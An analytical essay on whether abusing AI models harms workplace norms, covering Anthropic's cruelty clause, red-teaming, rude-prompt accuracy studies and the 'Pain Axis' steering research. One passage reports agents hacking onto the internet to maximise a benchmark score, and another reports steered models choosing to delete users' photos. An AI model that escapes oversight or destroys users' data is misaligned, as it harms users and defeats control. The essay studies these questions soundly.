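How readily rudeness spreads among staff seems to depend heavily on the workplace. Lab Manager's *In the Workplace, Incivility Begets Incivility, New Study Shows* describes a study that surveyed 70 employees three times a day for ten workdays. Being treated rudely reduced people's self-control and made them ruder later the same day, but mostly in workplaces where they thought everyone was out for themselves. Taylor, Locklear and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Targets and Instigators*, studied pairs of colleagues in the United States and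 China and found that the strength of the link between receiving rudeness and returning it depended on the norms people perceived. According to Gordon (2022), in *Rawls Research Spotlight*, two members of that team also reported that outbreaks of rudeness could often be traced to a single employee. Beliefs about how colleagues should treat one another affected rudeness more than beliefs about how they actually did.

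That last finding suggests that Owen's team leader could have made a big difference in March by saying what she expected, and a written company rule might have some of the same effect. But all of these studies concern rudeness to people, and none shows that rudeness to a machine can start rudeness spreading. The word-recognition result is a reason to think it might, since reading insults all day could bring rudeness to mind whoever the target is. Repeating Foulk's bookshop experiment with a video of someone abusing a chatbot would be an easy way to test this.

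### Reasons to deny that the target matters

An organisation that profits from a practice has a motive to believe the practice harms nobody. This is motivated denial, which psychologists have studied mainly in people who eat meat. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people thought kangaroos were less capable of suffering when researchers labelled them as food animals.

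De Freitas and colleagues looked for the same effect with robots. They asked participants to imagine robots indistinguishable from humans in body and mind, and showed them a video of an AI-generated character posing as one. Some participants were told nothing more, while others read either that the robots wear out and eventually die, or that they work in radioactive mines, where the radiation kills them early. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the robots could comprehend harm and how wrong it would be to harm or exploit them. The analysis covered the 519 people who passed a comprehension check.

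| What participants read | Capacity to comprehend harm | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 47 | 51 |
| The robots wear out and die | 49 | 49 |
| The robots die early from work in radioactive mines | 40 | 35 |

The first and last groups differed in moral concern by an effect size (d) of 0.57. If one person were picked at random from each group, there is about a 66% chance that the one who had read about the mines would show less concern. People who read that the robots wear out answered much like those who read nothing more, so the robots' death does not explain the difference.

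De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots a mind to avoid feeling uncomfortable about using them. But in their data, this denial seems to explain only a small part of the drop in concern, since lower ratings of the robots' ability to comprehend harm account for only about 4 of the 16 points. Participants may also have reasonably inferred that no engineer would send a robot into a deadly mine if it could suffer.

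The experiment also does not show how real organisations behave. The participants did not own a mine or earn money from one, so they had no profit motive, and they had no colleagues to agree with. They answered once, within minutes, about machines that do not exist. A better test would pay some participants out of the mine's earnings and see whether their concern fell further.

A company that denies models matter because it is convenient may get used to deciding who matters that way, even if models feel nothing and the company is right about them. It might next discount the distress of its own testers, which costs money to prevent. A company that sells companion chatbots may have the opposite incentive, because it does better if customers think the chatbot cares about them.

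### What animal laboratories have tried

Animal laboratories are the closest institutional comparison to AI companies whose work includes abusing models, with the major difference that the animals suffer. Laboratory staff routinely do things, with permission and for a purpose, that would be cruel elsewhere.

Laboratories have long worked with the "3Rs": replacing animals with other methods, reducing the number used, and refining procedures so they hurt less. Committees review planned experiments with these aims in mind. Over roughly the past decade, many laboratories have added what they call a culture of care. *Strengthening Workplace Well-Being in Research Animal Facilities* describes this as a commitment to animal welfare, sound science, openness about the research and support for employees. In *What Can Laboratory Animal Facility Managers Do*, von der Beck, Wissmann and colleagues (2024)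 say that the procedures in a culture of care aim to reduce distress in both animals and people.

It is much easier to show that promoting a culture of care in animal laboratories has changed the paperwork than that it has changed conduct. *3Rs-Related and Objective Indicators to Help Assess the Culture of Care* emphasizes that the culture is only a means to better outcomes, mainly for the animals. It also describes a 2017 discussion among laboratories in an international network. Several had begun to assess their culture by surveying staff or outsiders, and all could list useful indicators, but some had not yet used them in a formal assessment. Surveys record what people say about their workplace. Showing that their behavior has changed would require comparing how they handled animals before and after the change, and such comparisons seem to be lacking.

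Research on staff has found little sign of general indifference. *Perceptions of 3R implementation in European animal research*, a systematic review, found that most scientists have occasional ethical concerns about animal experiments. It also describes compassion fatigue, especially among caretakers, which is exhaustion from caring for suffering beings. As with slaughterhouse workers, the people most upset by the work may have left.

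Staff who work with laboratory animals seem to have better well-being when they have support from other people and some control over killing. *Professional Quality of Life in Research Involving Laboratory Animals* notes that staff with more compassion fatigue also reported less social support, and that many people who work with laboratory rodents in Spain never had the choice not to kill them. *Human-animal bonds*, a survey in Argentina with a low response rate, concludes that frequent killing and a lack of control over it may harm caretakers. An AI company could give testers similar control by letting them end a session or refuse a script.

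*Working with laboratory rodents in Spain* found that researchers were less aware of the animals' welfare than the facility's staff, who spent more time with them. If exposure alone hardened people, the staff would have been less aware. People who care about animals may choose jobs that involve more contact with them. Still, the result is a reason to watch an AI company's managers as well as its testers, since a manager who sees only a weekly chart has less chance to notice what the team is doing. All groups in the survey rarely talked about their work because they considered it sensitive. A team that does the same will seldom hear an outsider question its excuses.

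### The sceptical case

Programmers have sworn at computers for as long as computers have existed, and they routinely talk of "killing" processes, including "child" processes, and running "torture tests" on hardware. Yet software firms are not visibly crueller than banks or hospitals. If harsh talk about machines coarsened institutions much, people would probably have noticed by now.

This is a good argument against expecting a dramatic decline, but a weaker one against expecting a small decline, because nobody was measuring and because killed processes don't apologise first, as an AI system might. Sceptics can add that the main theories come from studies of shuttle disasters and frauds, where investigators already knew that something had gone badly wrong. Teams that told cruel jokes for a year and then got bored of them would not have been investigated.

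No study appears to have followed an AI laboratory over time to see whether its norms changed. The processes that Vaughan, Ashforth and Anand describe are plausible, and rudeness seems to spread between people to some extent. A team like Owen's is therefore a realistic possibility, but there is no basis for estimating how many exist.

### Signs that a norm has shifted

A manager can check documents and meetings for signs that a norm has shifted, without judging anyone's character. Each sign below could also have an innocent explanation.

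| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Testers keep abusing the model after they have their result | They are checking whether the failure repeats |
| Cruel jokes appear in manuals, forms or charts | Someone copied an old log without reading it |
| Nobody can say who introduced a practice or why | The reason was good, but the person who knew it has left |
| Newcomers who ask about a practice get teased instead of an answer | The team teases newcomers about everything |
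| People who object stop objecting or change teams | They got a convincing answer or a better job |
| The team tidies its logs before outsiders see them | The logs contain confidential information |
| Staff use the same mocking terms for users, data labellers or colleagues | Very few |

The last sign deserves the most weight because it is the only one in which the practice has clearly extended to people. It is also fairly easy to check, since the manager of Owen's team would only have to search the team's reviews of customer transcripts for the word "grovel".

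## The rules AI developers have written for users and for staff

Owen's manager could borrow from rules AI developers have already written, though most have a different purpose. Anthropic has gone furthest. It let Claude end abusive conversations in August 2025, and in November 2026 it began to forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Both measures are connected with its work on model welfare. If the models feel nothing, they can help only through their effects on people.

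### Letting Claude end a conversation

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the first models able to end conversations. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this ability part of its exploratory work on "potential model welfare". In tests before the release, Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harm, produced text resembling distress when users pushed it, and tended to end such conversations once it could. techyes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations* quotes the company describing this as a "pattern of apparent distress". This phrase describes the model's output, and Anthropic leaves open whether the model feels anything.

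Claude is supposed to end a conversation only as a last resort, after it has refused several times and tried to redirect the user. It is not supposed to end the conversation if the user seems likely to harm themselves or someone else. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*, the user can start a new chat afterwards.

Ending the conversation takes the reward away from someone who enjoys the pleading, at least until he opens another. But it could also become the reward if he starts to count each ended conversation as a win. Anthropic could find out which is more common by checking whether people abuse Claude less after it has ended a conversation with them. Goa notes that the company has not even published how often Claude ends conversations.

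### The clause against cruelty

Anthropic revises its usage rules every year. In its *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, the company said that most of the changes clarified existing rules, and it listed abusive behaviour toward its models among the other matters addressed. The new rules took effect on 12 November.

In Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the rule about insulting the model is the last of nine items under the heading "Do Not Engage in Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". Almost all of the other eight concern harm to people, such as promoting suicide, making intimate images of someone without consent, or organising harassment. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), which records earlier versions, includes a heading from the spring that read "Do Not Create Psychologically or Emotionally Harmful Content". If this was the same section,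 Anthropic widened it from what people produce with Claude to how they behave, which allowed it to cover insults to the model.

However, Anthropic's rule about models is narrower than its rule about people. Another item in the section forbids users to bully or humiliate individuals, without qualification. The item about models applies only if the abuse is both sustained and needless, so a single vicious message to Claude would not break it.

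The policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services". This includes companies that build products on Claude and the customers who use those products, so someone who torments a shop's chatbot may be breaking Anthropic's rules without knowing that the chatbot runs on Claude. Anthropic also holds users responsible for the agents they build, so a person can't avoid the clause by having software send the abuse. The clause does not protect other companies' models, so it would not have applied to the "AI Torture Chamber", a project that went viral days before the announcement and used a model made by Alibaba.

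### What is exempt

CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the ban is for extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". *Is AI conscious?*, a critical newsletter essay by Elgan (2026), quotes the exemptions for ordinary frustration and pushback, dark creative themes, and model testing and research.

These exemptions are in the announcement but not in the policy, although Anthropic writes other exceptions directly into the policy, such as one for authorised security research. Testers can therefore rely only on the announcement and the word "needless" in the policy. Anthropic also forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorisation, so an outside tester may insult Claude to see how it responds, but needs permission to trick it into producing something harmful.

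Some users could also claim that their rudeness has a purpose, even if the reasoning is poor. An engineer, for example, might believe that rude prompts produce more accurate answers. EconoTimes describes a test by Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar in which ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly after the rudest prompts and 80.8% after the most polite ones. With 50 questions, that is a difference of two answers. Ziqi Yin and colleagues had earlier found that impolite wording often lowered performance.

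The harder problem is that the messages may not show the user's purpose, since a tester and a user who torments a chatbot for fun could send the same ones. Anthropic might infer the purpose from context, such as a company account that sends the same script to several versions of a model, but a tester who improvises would look much like an abuser. It therefore seems sensible that the usual penalty is only a closed conversation.

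### Enforcement

EconoTimes reports that ending the conversation remains Anthropic's primary response on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming tool. Sood (2026) notes in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the company does not explicitly mention banning users for cruelty. It could still ban them, because the policy's general sanctions apply to every rule. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

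If the aim were to change people's habits, a warning would probably be more useful than closing the chat, because the person would learn what they did wrong and that someone had noticed.

### Which practices the clause reaches

The clause does not prohibit most mistreatment of AI systems. Most of the hostile messages that Searchable counted came after the chatbot failed, and Anthropic exempts that sort of frustration. It also exempts red-teaming and research. Threats in prompts usually have a purpose. Degrading jokes between colleagues involve no input to Claude, so the policy does not cover them.

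The rule still forbids sustained torment for its own sake, which is also the clearest example of a vicious act under the argument from character. The rule fits the argument from consequences much less well. If repetition wears down people's reluctance to hurt, a tester who improvises abuse for six hours a day is at greater risk than a bored user who does it once a week, yet only the user is breaking the rule.

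The exemption for testing makes sense if the benefits of testing outweigh the risk. Animal laboratories use similar reasoning, but a committee first asks whether a smaller or gentler experiment would do. Anthropic's clause sets no such condition for testing by users, so it apparently exempts someone who runs ten thousand hopeless tasks when a hundred would have shown the same thing.

### The reason for the clause

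Anthropic gives no separate reason for the clause in the policy, which generally aims to prevent "real-world harm". Elgan traces the clause to the company's research on model welfare and complains that a document meant to protect people from AI now also protects AI. EconoTimes reports it alongside Anthropic's inquiry into whether AI systems have interests, and adds that the company is uncertain about its models' moral status. The clause does not seem to be aimed at improving users' character.

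Others have offered their own reasons. SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that the rule might protect the model, the user, or everyone else, including future models trained on records of how people treat current ones. Harkness gives the Kantian reason. Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services firm whom Goa quotes, sets aside the question of consciousness and compares AI systems to a mirror that reflects "what we put in, at scale".

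Stakeman's mirror comparison fits what happens within a conversation better than what happens beyond it. ChatGPT has matched users' swearing in heated exchanges, so a person who starts an argument may get abuse back. But one user's insults do not obviously affect other users' conversations. EconoTimes explains that Claude's optional memory can carry context between chats, and that Anthropic may use some consumer conversations to improve later models. Neither is evidence that an insult permanently changes a model already in use.

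If researchers proved that no current model feels anything, a rule made for the model's sake would lose its justification, but this wouldn't affect any justification for a rule made for the user's sake. An employer who copies Anthropic's wording to protect staff should therefore not copy Anthropic's reason for it.

### Promises that bind Anthropic

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model and which it uses in training. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attacks the constitution's main passages on welfare in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He quotes Anthropic as writing that it is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". The constitution also says that Anthropic cares about being honest with Claude but weighs this against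 other needs, such as testing the model in artificial scenarios.

Even people inside Anthropic can only guess how likely it is that its models are conscious. Goa reports that internal estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranged from 0.15% to 15%. In April 2025, Kyle Fish, the company's first dedicated welfare researcher, put the chance at about 15% for models at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on testing that accompanies a new model) that the model answered 15 to 20% when asked how likely it was to be conscious.

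Some of Anthropic's promises are more concrete. It has promised to preserve the weights of retired models (the numbers that make up each model) for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Suleyman writes that in February 2026 staff held a "retirement interview" with Claude Opus 3, that the model's answers included a wish to go on sharing its "musings and reflections", and that Anthropic set up a blog for it.

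Employees have to conduct the interviews and keep the files that these promises require. The promises might also affect the company's norms, since a person who has just asked a model about its preferences may feel awkward about mocking it an hour later. But they cover only what happens when a model is retired, not what testers write to it every day, so a team could keep them all and still chart a grovel score every week.

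The cruelty clause may not apply to such a team either. Read literally, "anyone who submits inputs" includes an Anthropic employee who uses Claude.ai at home. But an unreleased model on an internal server may not count as one of the company's "products or services", and the exemption for testing and research would cover most of what employees do to it anyway. A rule for users is therefore a poor substitute for a rule for staff, who have the most contact with a model when it is most compliant or sounds most distressed.

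### Guidance for researchers

In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed five principles for organisations that study AI consciousness or might build conscious systems by accident. Under these principles, organisations should prioritise research on how to assess consciousness and prevent suffering. They should try to build conscious systems only if doing so would serve those aims and they can keep the risk of suffering low. They should also proceed in phases, share knowledge without helping irresponsible people, and avoid overconfident public claims in either direction.

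These principles resemble the rules of an animal laboratory more than Anthropic's clause does, because they cover whether an experiment is worth doing at all. They would apply most directly to a researcher who deliberately tries to create suffering, and hardly at all to one who enjoys the output of a system that everyone agrees feels nothing. Guidance meant to protect the model will usually have this gap, because it gives nobody a reason to object to a researcher's behavior when the model is not at risk.

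The principle about public claims is an exception because it protects people. A laboratory that describes its results as "torture" or "agony" may lead readers to see feelings in a machine, and experiments by Kim and McGill suggest that doing so can make them think less of one another.

### What other developers have done

OpenAI's best-known rules cover how its models should behave toward people. Its Model Spec, published on 27 October 2025, includes principles such as giving people trustworthy safety information and being open about the rules behind a model's behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow these principles but does not require it. The principles do not cover how people should speak to a model, so they offer no direct guidance on mistreatment.

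A developer can also respond to abuse through the product, without writing a rule. In the test by Guey and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often ended the conversation, though this may have been an unintended by-product of training. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, responded to Anthropic's feature in August 2025 by posting that torturing AI is not OK, but Grok 4.5 usually kept working in the test by Guey and colleagues.

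Differences like these may affect users more than the wording of a policy that few of them read. A person who abuses a chatbot immediately sees whether it apologises, carries on or ends the conversation.

### Suleyman's case against model welfare

Suleyman published his essay on 16 September 2026, about three weeks before Anthropic announced the clause, so he was criticizing the constitution. The essay, which is not Microsoft policy, argues that developers should agree on norms for the documents they use in training, so that nobody trains a model to act as if it had feelings or rights. These norms would also be rules for staff, but would cover what staff teach a model rather than how they treat it.

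He has three main objections to Anthropic's approach. He calls its reasoning circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and people then take Claude's expressions of uncertainty as a sign that it may be a moral patient. He objects that the company makes Claude seem to have a self by deliberately giving it human qualities, for example by encouraging it to be curious about its own existence. And he argues that consciousness is very likely biological, since it probably evolved to help bodies stay alive, and language models have no bodies.

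The circularity argument is sound but limited. If a developer trains a model to express uncertainty about its consciousness, the model's self-assigned probability of 15 to 20% is very weak evidence. But a denial from a model trained to deny that it feels anything would be no better, so the argument rules out one kind of evidence without showing that models aren't conscious. That conclusion has to rest on the argument about biology, which Suleyman presents as likely but not settled.

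Suleyman considers his argument about control even more important. He thinks a system more capable than humanity would be hard to control, and one that also believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He cites an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and hacked their way onto the internet. He asks readers to imagine that those agents had also believed their creators were unfairly imprisoning them.

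The incident is alarming, but it only weakly supports this argument, because by his own account the agents did all of it without believing they had rights. It shows that agents can escape control in pursuit of a score. Researchers could test whether agents that believe they have rights are more likely to do this by training otherwise identical models on documents with and without the passages he dislikes.

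These objections do little to undermine a rule meant to benefit the people who follow it. Someone can agree with Suleyman that models are "internally hollow" and still not want staff to spend their time making one beg. Suleyman's objection to humanlike training may even support the worry about character. If Anthropic's methods make Claude seem more like a person, abusing Claude is more likely to engage whatever restrains people from abusing one another. A developer who shared both concerns would train the model to seem less human, as Johnson and Verdicchio proposed for robots, and would then have less need for a rule.

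### Whether the rule encourages attachment to software

Much of the public reaction was hostile. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Usage Policy Ban on 'Abusive or Cruel Behavior' Toward Claude AI* (2026) describes a backlash over empathy for AI, users' control over a product, and whether software should be treated like a person. In The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, William Hughes mocks Anthropic as a company horrified by a chatbot typing "Ow". The Patriot Post's *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* (2026), a conservative opinion column, calls the clause an attack on human dignity and part of a sustained campaign to get people to treat AI as conscious.

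The column's claim about Anthropic's motive would be hard to prove, but the effect it warns of is possible whatever Anthropic intended. The clause appears in a list of ways to hurt people and uses the word "cruel". A lonely user who reads it might reasonably conclude that the company behind his chatbot thinks the chatbot can be hurt. He may then find it harder to leave a companion that seems to need him.

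Anthropic's defenders can reply that the clause requires very little, since a user can comply by closing the window and never returning. Most users will never read the policy, and they are far more likely to form an attachment because a chatbot is warm and always available than because of the ninth item in a list of prohibited conduct.

This reply is convincing about the clause alone but less so about the publicity. Far more people saw headlines about "cruelty" to a chatbot than will read the rule. If those headlines work like the descriptions of emotionally capable AI that Kim and McGill tested, they could make readers less generous to human workers. A similar experiment could give participants the cruelty clause with a reason about the model's welfare, the same clause with a reason about the user's conduct, or an unrelated rule about spam. If only the welfare reason made people attribute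 feelings to the chatbot or give less to human staff, developers could keep the rule but explain it in terms of the user's conduct.

Prada (2026), in *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, raises a different concern, about how an industry that protects a chatbot treats people. Companies can protect both, since letting a chatbot close a conversation takes almost nothing from anyone. But comparing how they treat each is a fair test of their priorities. Most of the companies in the study by Ren and colleagues gave their red-teamers no formal psychological support. A company that had a rule about insulting its models but no counsellor for the workers it pays to insult them would be neglecting the workers, who are the only party known to suffer.

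### The rules compared

The table includes proposals as well as rules in force.

| Rule or proposal | Who is bound | What it forbids or requires | What is exempt | Whom it is said to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conversation-ending feature, August 2025 | Nobody formally; Claude may close the chat | Stops persistent abuse after refusals and redirection | Users who seem at risk of harming themselves or others | The model, if it has welfare |
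| Anthropic's cruelty clause, November 2026 | Anyone who submits inputs to its products or services | Sustained and needless abuse or cruelty toward its models | Frustration, pushback, dark fiction, testing and research | No reason in the policy; coverage links it to model welfare |
| Anthropic's promises about retirement | Anthropic | Keep the weights and interview the model first | None reported | The model, if it has welfare |
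| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | OpenAI's models; outside developers only by encouragement | Principles for how models behave toward people | Not applicable to abuse of models | People |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles, 2025 | Organisations that adopt them | Limits on building systems that might be conscious, and on overconfident claims | Work that helps to understand consciousness or prevent suffering, if the risk is low | Possibly conscious systems, and the public |
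| Suleyman's proposed norm, September 2026 | Developers who write training documents | Training models to act as if they had feelings or rights | None stated | People, through control over AI |

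## Judging a practice and writing a rule for staff, with worked cases

A manager who finds abusive messages in a chat log has to decide what to do about them long before researchers settle whether such habits spread to people. She can judge the practice in six steps:

1. Describe the act without loaded words. Write down what the person typed or ran and what the model returned, leaving out both "torture" and "just a bit of fun".
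2. State the purpose, including what result would finish the job.
3. Ask whether a less cruel form would serve, such as fewer messages, a milder script, or software instead of a person.
4. Ask who does it, how often and with what attitude.
5. Ask who sees it.
6. Weigh the cost of stopping.

The manager should start with purpose and alternatives because they are easier to check than attitude. If she starts with attitude, she will end up arguing about whether a colleague is cruel, which she can rarely settle from a log. The last question is what would be lost by stopping. She should answer it by considering what would be lost by switching to the mildest form of the practice that works, and she has to look for that form first.

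### A red-teamer plays an abuser

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its support chatbot insults customers who insult it. A tester has two afternoons to hold 20 conversations, in which she moves from complaints to personal abuse. She ends each one when the chatbot insults her, or after 15 messages.

The plan specifies which failure she is looking for and when she will stop, so the act and its purpose are clear. Part of the work could be done less cruelly by having software send a fixed script, as Guey and colleagues did. She could then improvise only where a message has to build on the chatbot's last reply.

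She may feel uneasy, which is no sign that she is doing anything wrong. *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, an essay by someone who began attacking models through their internal workings in 2023, likens this work to a story in which a villain takes over a victim's movements while the victim stays fully conscious. If models feel nothing, the comparison fails, but the tester's discomfort is still real. The bank should let her decline the work, and it can offer the rotation and debriefing that other professions use.

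She should go ahead with the test. If the bank cancelled it, customers would discover the fault instead. The engineers who fix the chatbot will need only the insulting reply and the few messages before it, so nobody has to read all 20 transcripts. The answer would change if she kept abusing the chatbot after it had failed, because the stated purpose would no longer explain the abuse.

### An engineer insults a coding agent every day

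A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and run code with little supervision. Suppose an engineer calls his agent a moron about ten times a day, nearly always after it breaks something that worked.

He might say that it lets off steam or makes the agent try harder. But venting does little to reduce anger, and the experiments on rude prompts give him no good reason to expect better code. He could easily be less cruel by saying which test failed and what he expected instead, which is information the agent needs anyway.

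The timing of the insults suggests irritation. If he also insulted the agent when it had done well, or kept insulting it to get more apologies, contempt or enjoyment would be a more likely explanation. Either way, any effect on how he treats colleagues is probably too small for his manager to detect.

The better reason to speak to him is that other people may see the messages. Agent transcripts often end up attached to code that colleagues review, and a trainee who reads "are you stupid?" under a failed test may wonder what the engineer would write about her own failures. Stopping would take him almost no effort. His manager should ask him to keep insults out of anything colleagues read, but should not treat it as misconduct. If he swears at the agent in a private window, the manager can leave him alone.

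### A team shares a prompt full of insults

Suppose a team keeps a standard prompt that opens by calling the model an idiot, because somebody read that rudeness raises scores. The belief goes back to Dobariya and Kumar's *Mind Your Tone* (2025). They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, and put each to GPT-4o in five tones. The very polite prompts began with phrases such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and the very rude ones with the likes of "Hey gofer, figure this out." Over ten runs, average accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite to 82.2% for neutral and 84.8% for very rude.

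The four-point gap was statistically significant, but the test compared ten runs of the same 50 questions. The gap was therefore not a fluke of one run, but it might not appear with other questions. Dobariya and Kumar called the work preliminary and advised against using hostile prompts in practice, partly because these might contribute to harmful habits of communication.

The advantage mostly disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the 50-question test in February 2026 (*Mind Your Tone*, 2026). GPT-4o scored 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones. Neutral prompts, previously in the middle, scored lowest at 80.4%. They also tried 570 questions from a standard benchmark covering 57 subjects, and added a threatening tone with lines such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you."

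| Model, 570 questions | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about one. The most useful warning for the team is that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored eight points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the 50 questions, but four points lower on the 570. A team that had tested its prompt on the 50 questions would have adopted an insult that made the model perform worse.

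Other experiments also provide little evidence that rude prompts work better. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though tone made no significant difference to Gemini's results. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 22,500 replies to prompts in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depended on both the model and the language. Llama's scores varied by 11.5% with tone, while GPT's varied less.

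These models are older than the ones many teams now use, so the team should test its own. It could run the same real tasks with the insult, without it, and with a neutral line of about the same length, such as "Read the question twice before answering." The neutral line is needed because the insult also makes the prompt longer, and any extra sentence might change the answers. If the insult changed the outcome of one task in ten, the team would need about 490 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain.

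Attitude hardly matters here, since software sends the prompt thousands of times and nobody writes the insult anew each time. Visibility matters more, because every new colleague who opens the file learns that this is how the team writes and may copy the line into other prompts without knowing why it is there. The team should delete the insult unless a test shows a gain that neutral wording can't match. If it keeps the line, it should record the test result beside it so that someone can remove the line when the model changes. Kumar suggested a more thorough remedy when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that structured interfaces had some value. A form with fixed fields for the question and the answer leaves no room for tone.

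### The "AI Torture Chamber"

In late September 2026, a user of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published a project called the AI Torture Chamber. Its software added a pattern of numbers to the internal calculations of several freely available language models while they wrote, and recorded how the text changed. According to SmarterArticles, the user described the project as steering models into strong negative and positive states and measuring what they say and do. As the negative pattern got stronger, nearly all the text read as suffering, until beyond a certain strength the models only repeated themselves.

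*The AI Torture Chamber* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of the news coverage, found that this description uses neither "torture" nor "chamber", although seven of the eight news reports it checked used both words. The builder did choose the name, which probably affected how people judged the project more than anything the software did.

### What the "Pain Axis" paper found

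The method came from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*. They wrote 200 short sentences. Half described pain, such as injury, grief, humiliation or repeated failure, and half described other things, such as fear, anger or sunlight on the skin. They gave the sentences to 25 models and recorded each model's internal activity as a list of numbers. They then subtracted the average for the other sentences from the average for the pain sentences and filtered out some unrelated variation. They call the resulting pattern the pain direction. A randomly chosen pain sentence matched this pattern better than a randomly chosen other sentence 93 to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

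In all 25 models, the pattern was stronger when a user insulted or manipulated the model than when a user described their own suffering. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pattern to a model completing a bland sentence, such as one about putting receipts in a drawer, the model wrote that it was worthless or a failure, and it rarely mentioned physical pain.

They then gave a choice of two buttons to versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that they had trained to stop denying having feelings. The main results come from the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When one button would delete the user's poems and family photos and the other did nothing, the model chose deletion 0% of the time normally, 13% with a random pattern added and 75% with the pain pattern. When the button would delete the model's own weights instead, it chose deletion equally often.

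The first version of the paper interpreted such choices as attempts to relieve pain. The revised version rightly drops this claim. When the pain pattern was added, the model pressed a button labelled as relieving its pain, with no downside, only 56% of the time, compared with 86% normally. When asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, it gave the harmful one as the answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. So the pattern seems to disrupt whatever normally keeps the model away from harmful options, without giving it a motive to escape. The effect also appeared only within a narrow range of strengths. Tagliabue and colleagues write that they have not shown that the model consciously experiences anything.

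Their tests included 140 conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model. With no pattern added, the model never chose the deletion button in 560 trials. The engineer's insults are therefore unlikely to provoke his coding agent into deleting his files, although a model that avoids such an extreme option might still do something milder.

### Papers that limit the result

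In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried the same 200 sentences on word vectors, which are lists of numbers recording which words tend to appear near each other. This method does not process a sentence as a whole, yet it separated pain sentences from the others with 85 to 88% success on the same measure. Detecting "pain" in a model's internal activity is therefore weak evidence of an inner state, because much of that information is already in the words. Barenholtz does not dispute the button results, which word vectors cannot address. In their October revision, Tagliabue and colleagues added a similar test and found that word vectors did not reproduce the large difference between insults to the model and the user's own suffering.

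In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Emilio Ferrara (2026) asked whether models can detect that the pattern is active. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier could read the added pattern from the model's activity almost perfectly. Ferrara confirmed that the pattern makes the model delete photos. But the claim that the pattern responds to harm to the model rather than to the user held only at some early and middle stages of the model's processing.

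Salvaggio (2026) raises a third doubt in *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research*. The sentences ended with "I feel:", so the pattern may track the pain of whoever is about to speak, who need not be the model. He compares the work to an experiment in which Anthropic amplified a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude began to answer as if it were the bridge, but nobody concluded that it was one.

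These papers make it less likely that the project hurt a model, but they leave open whether building it was bad for the builder or the audience.

### Who objected, and on what ground

The campaign against the project began out of concern for the models. On 29 September a user of X asked others to report it to GitHub en masse and called the models' "testimony of pain" horrendous. In *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*, written for 404 Media, Koebler (2026) scornfully called the project a "glorified text adventure game" and the concern for the models a sign of how far a subset of Silicon Valley had lost its way. If models feel nothing, he is right about the campaign. But this doesn't answer the argument about character, because a person can also play a text adventure because they enjoy the begging.

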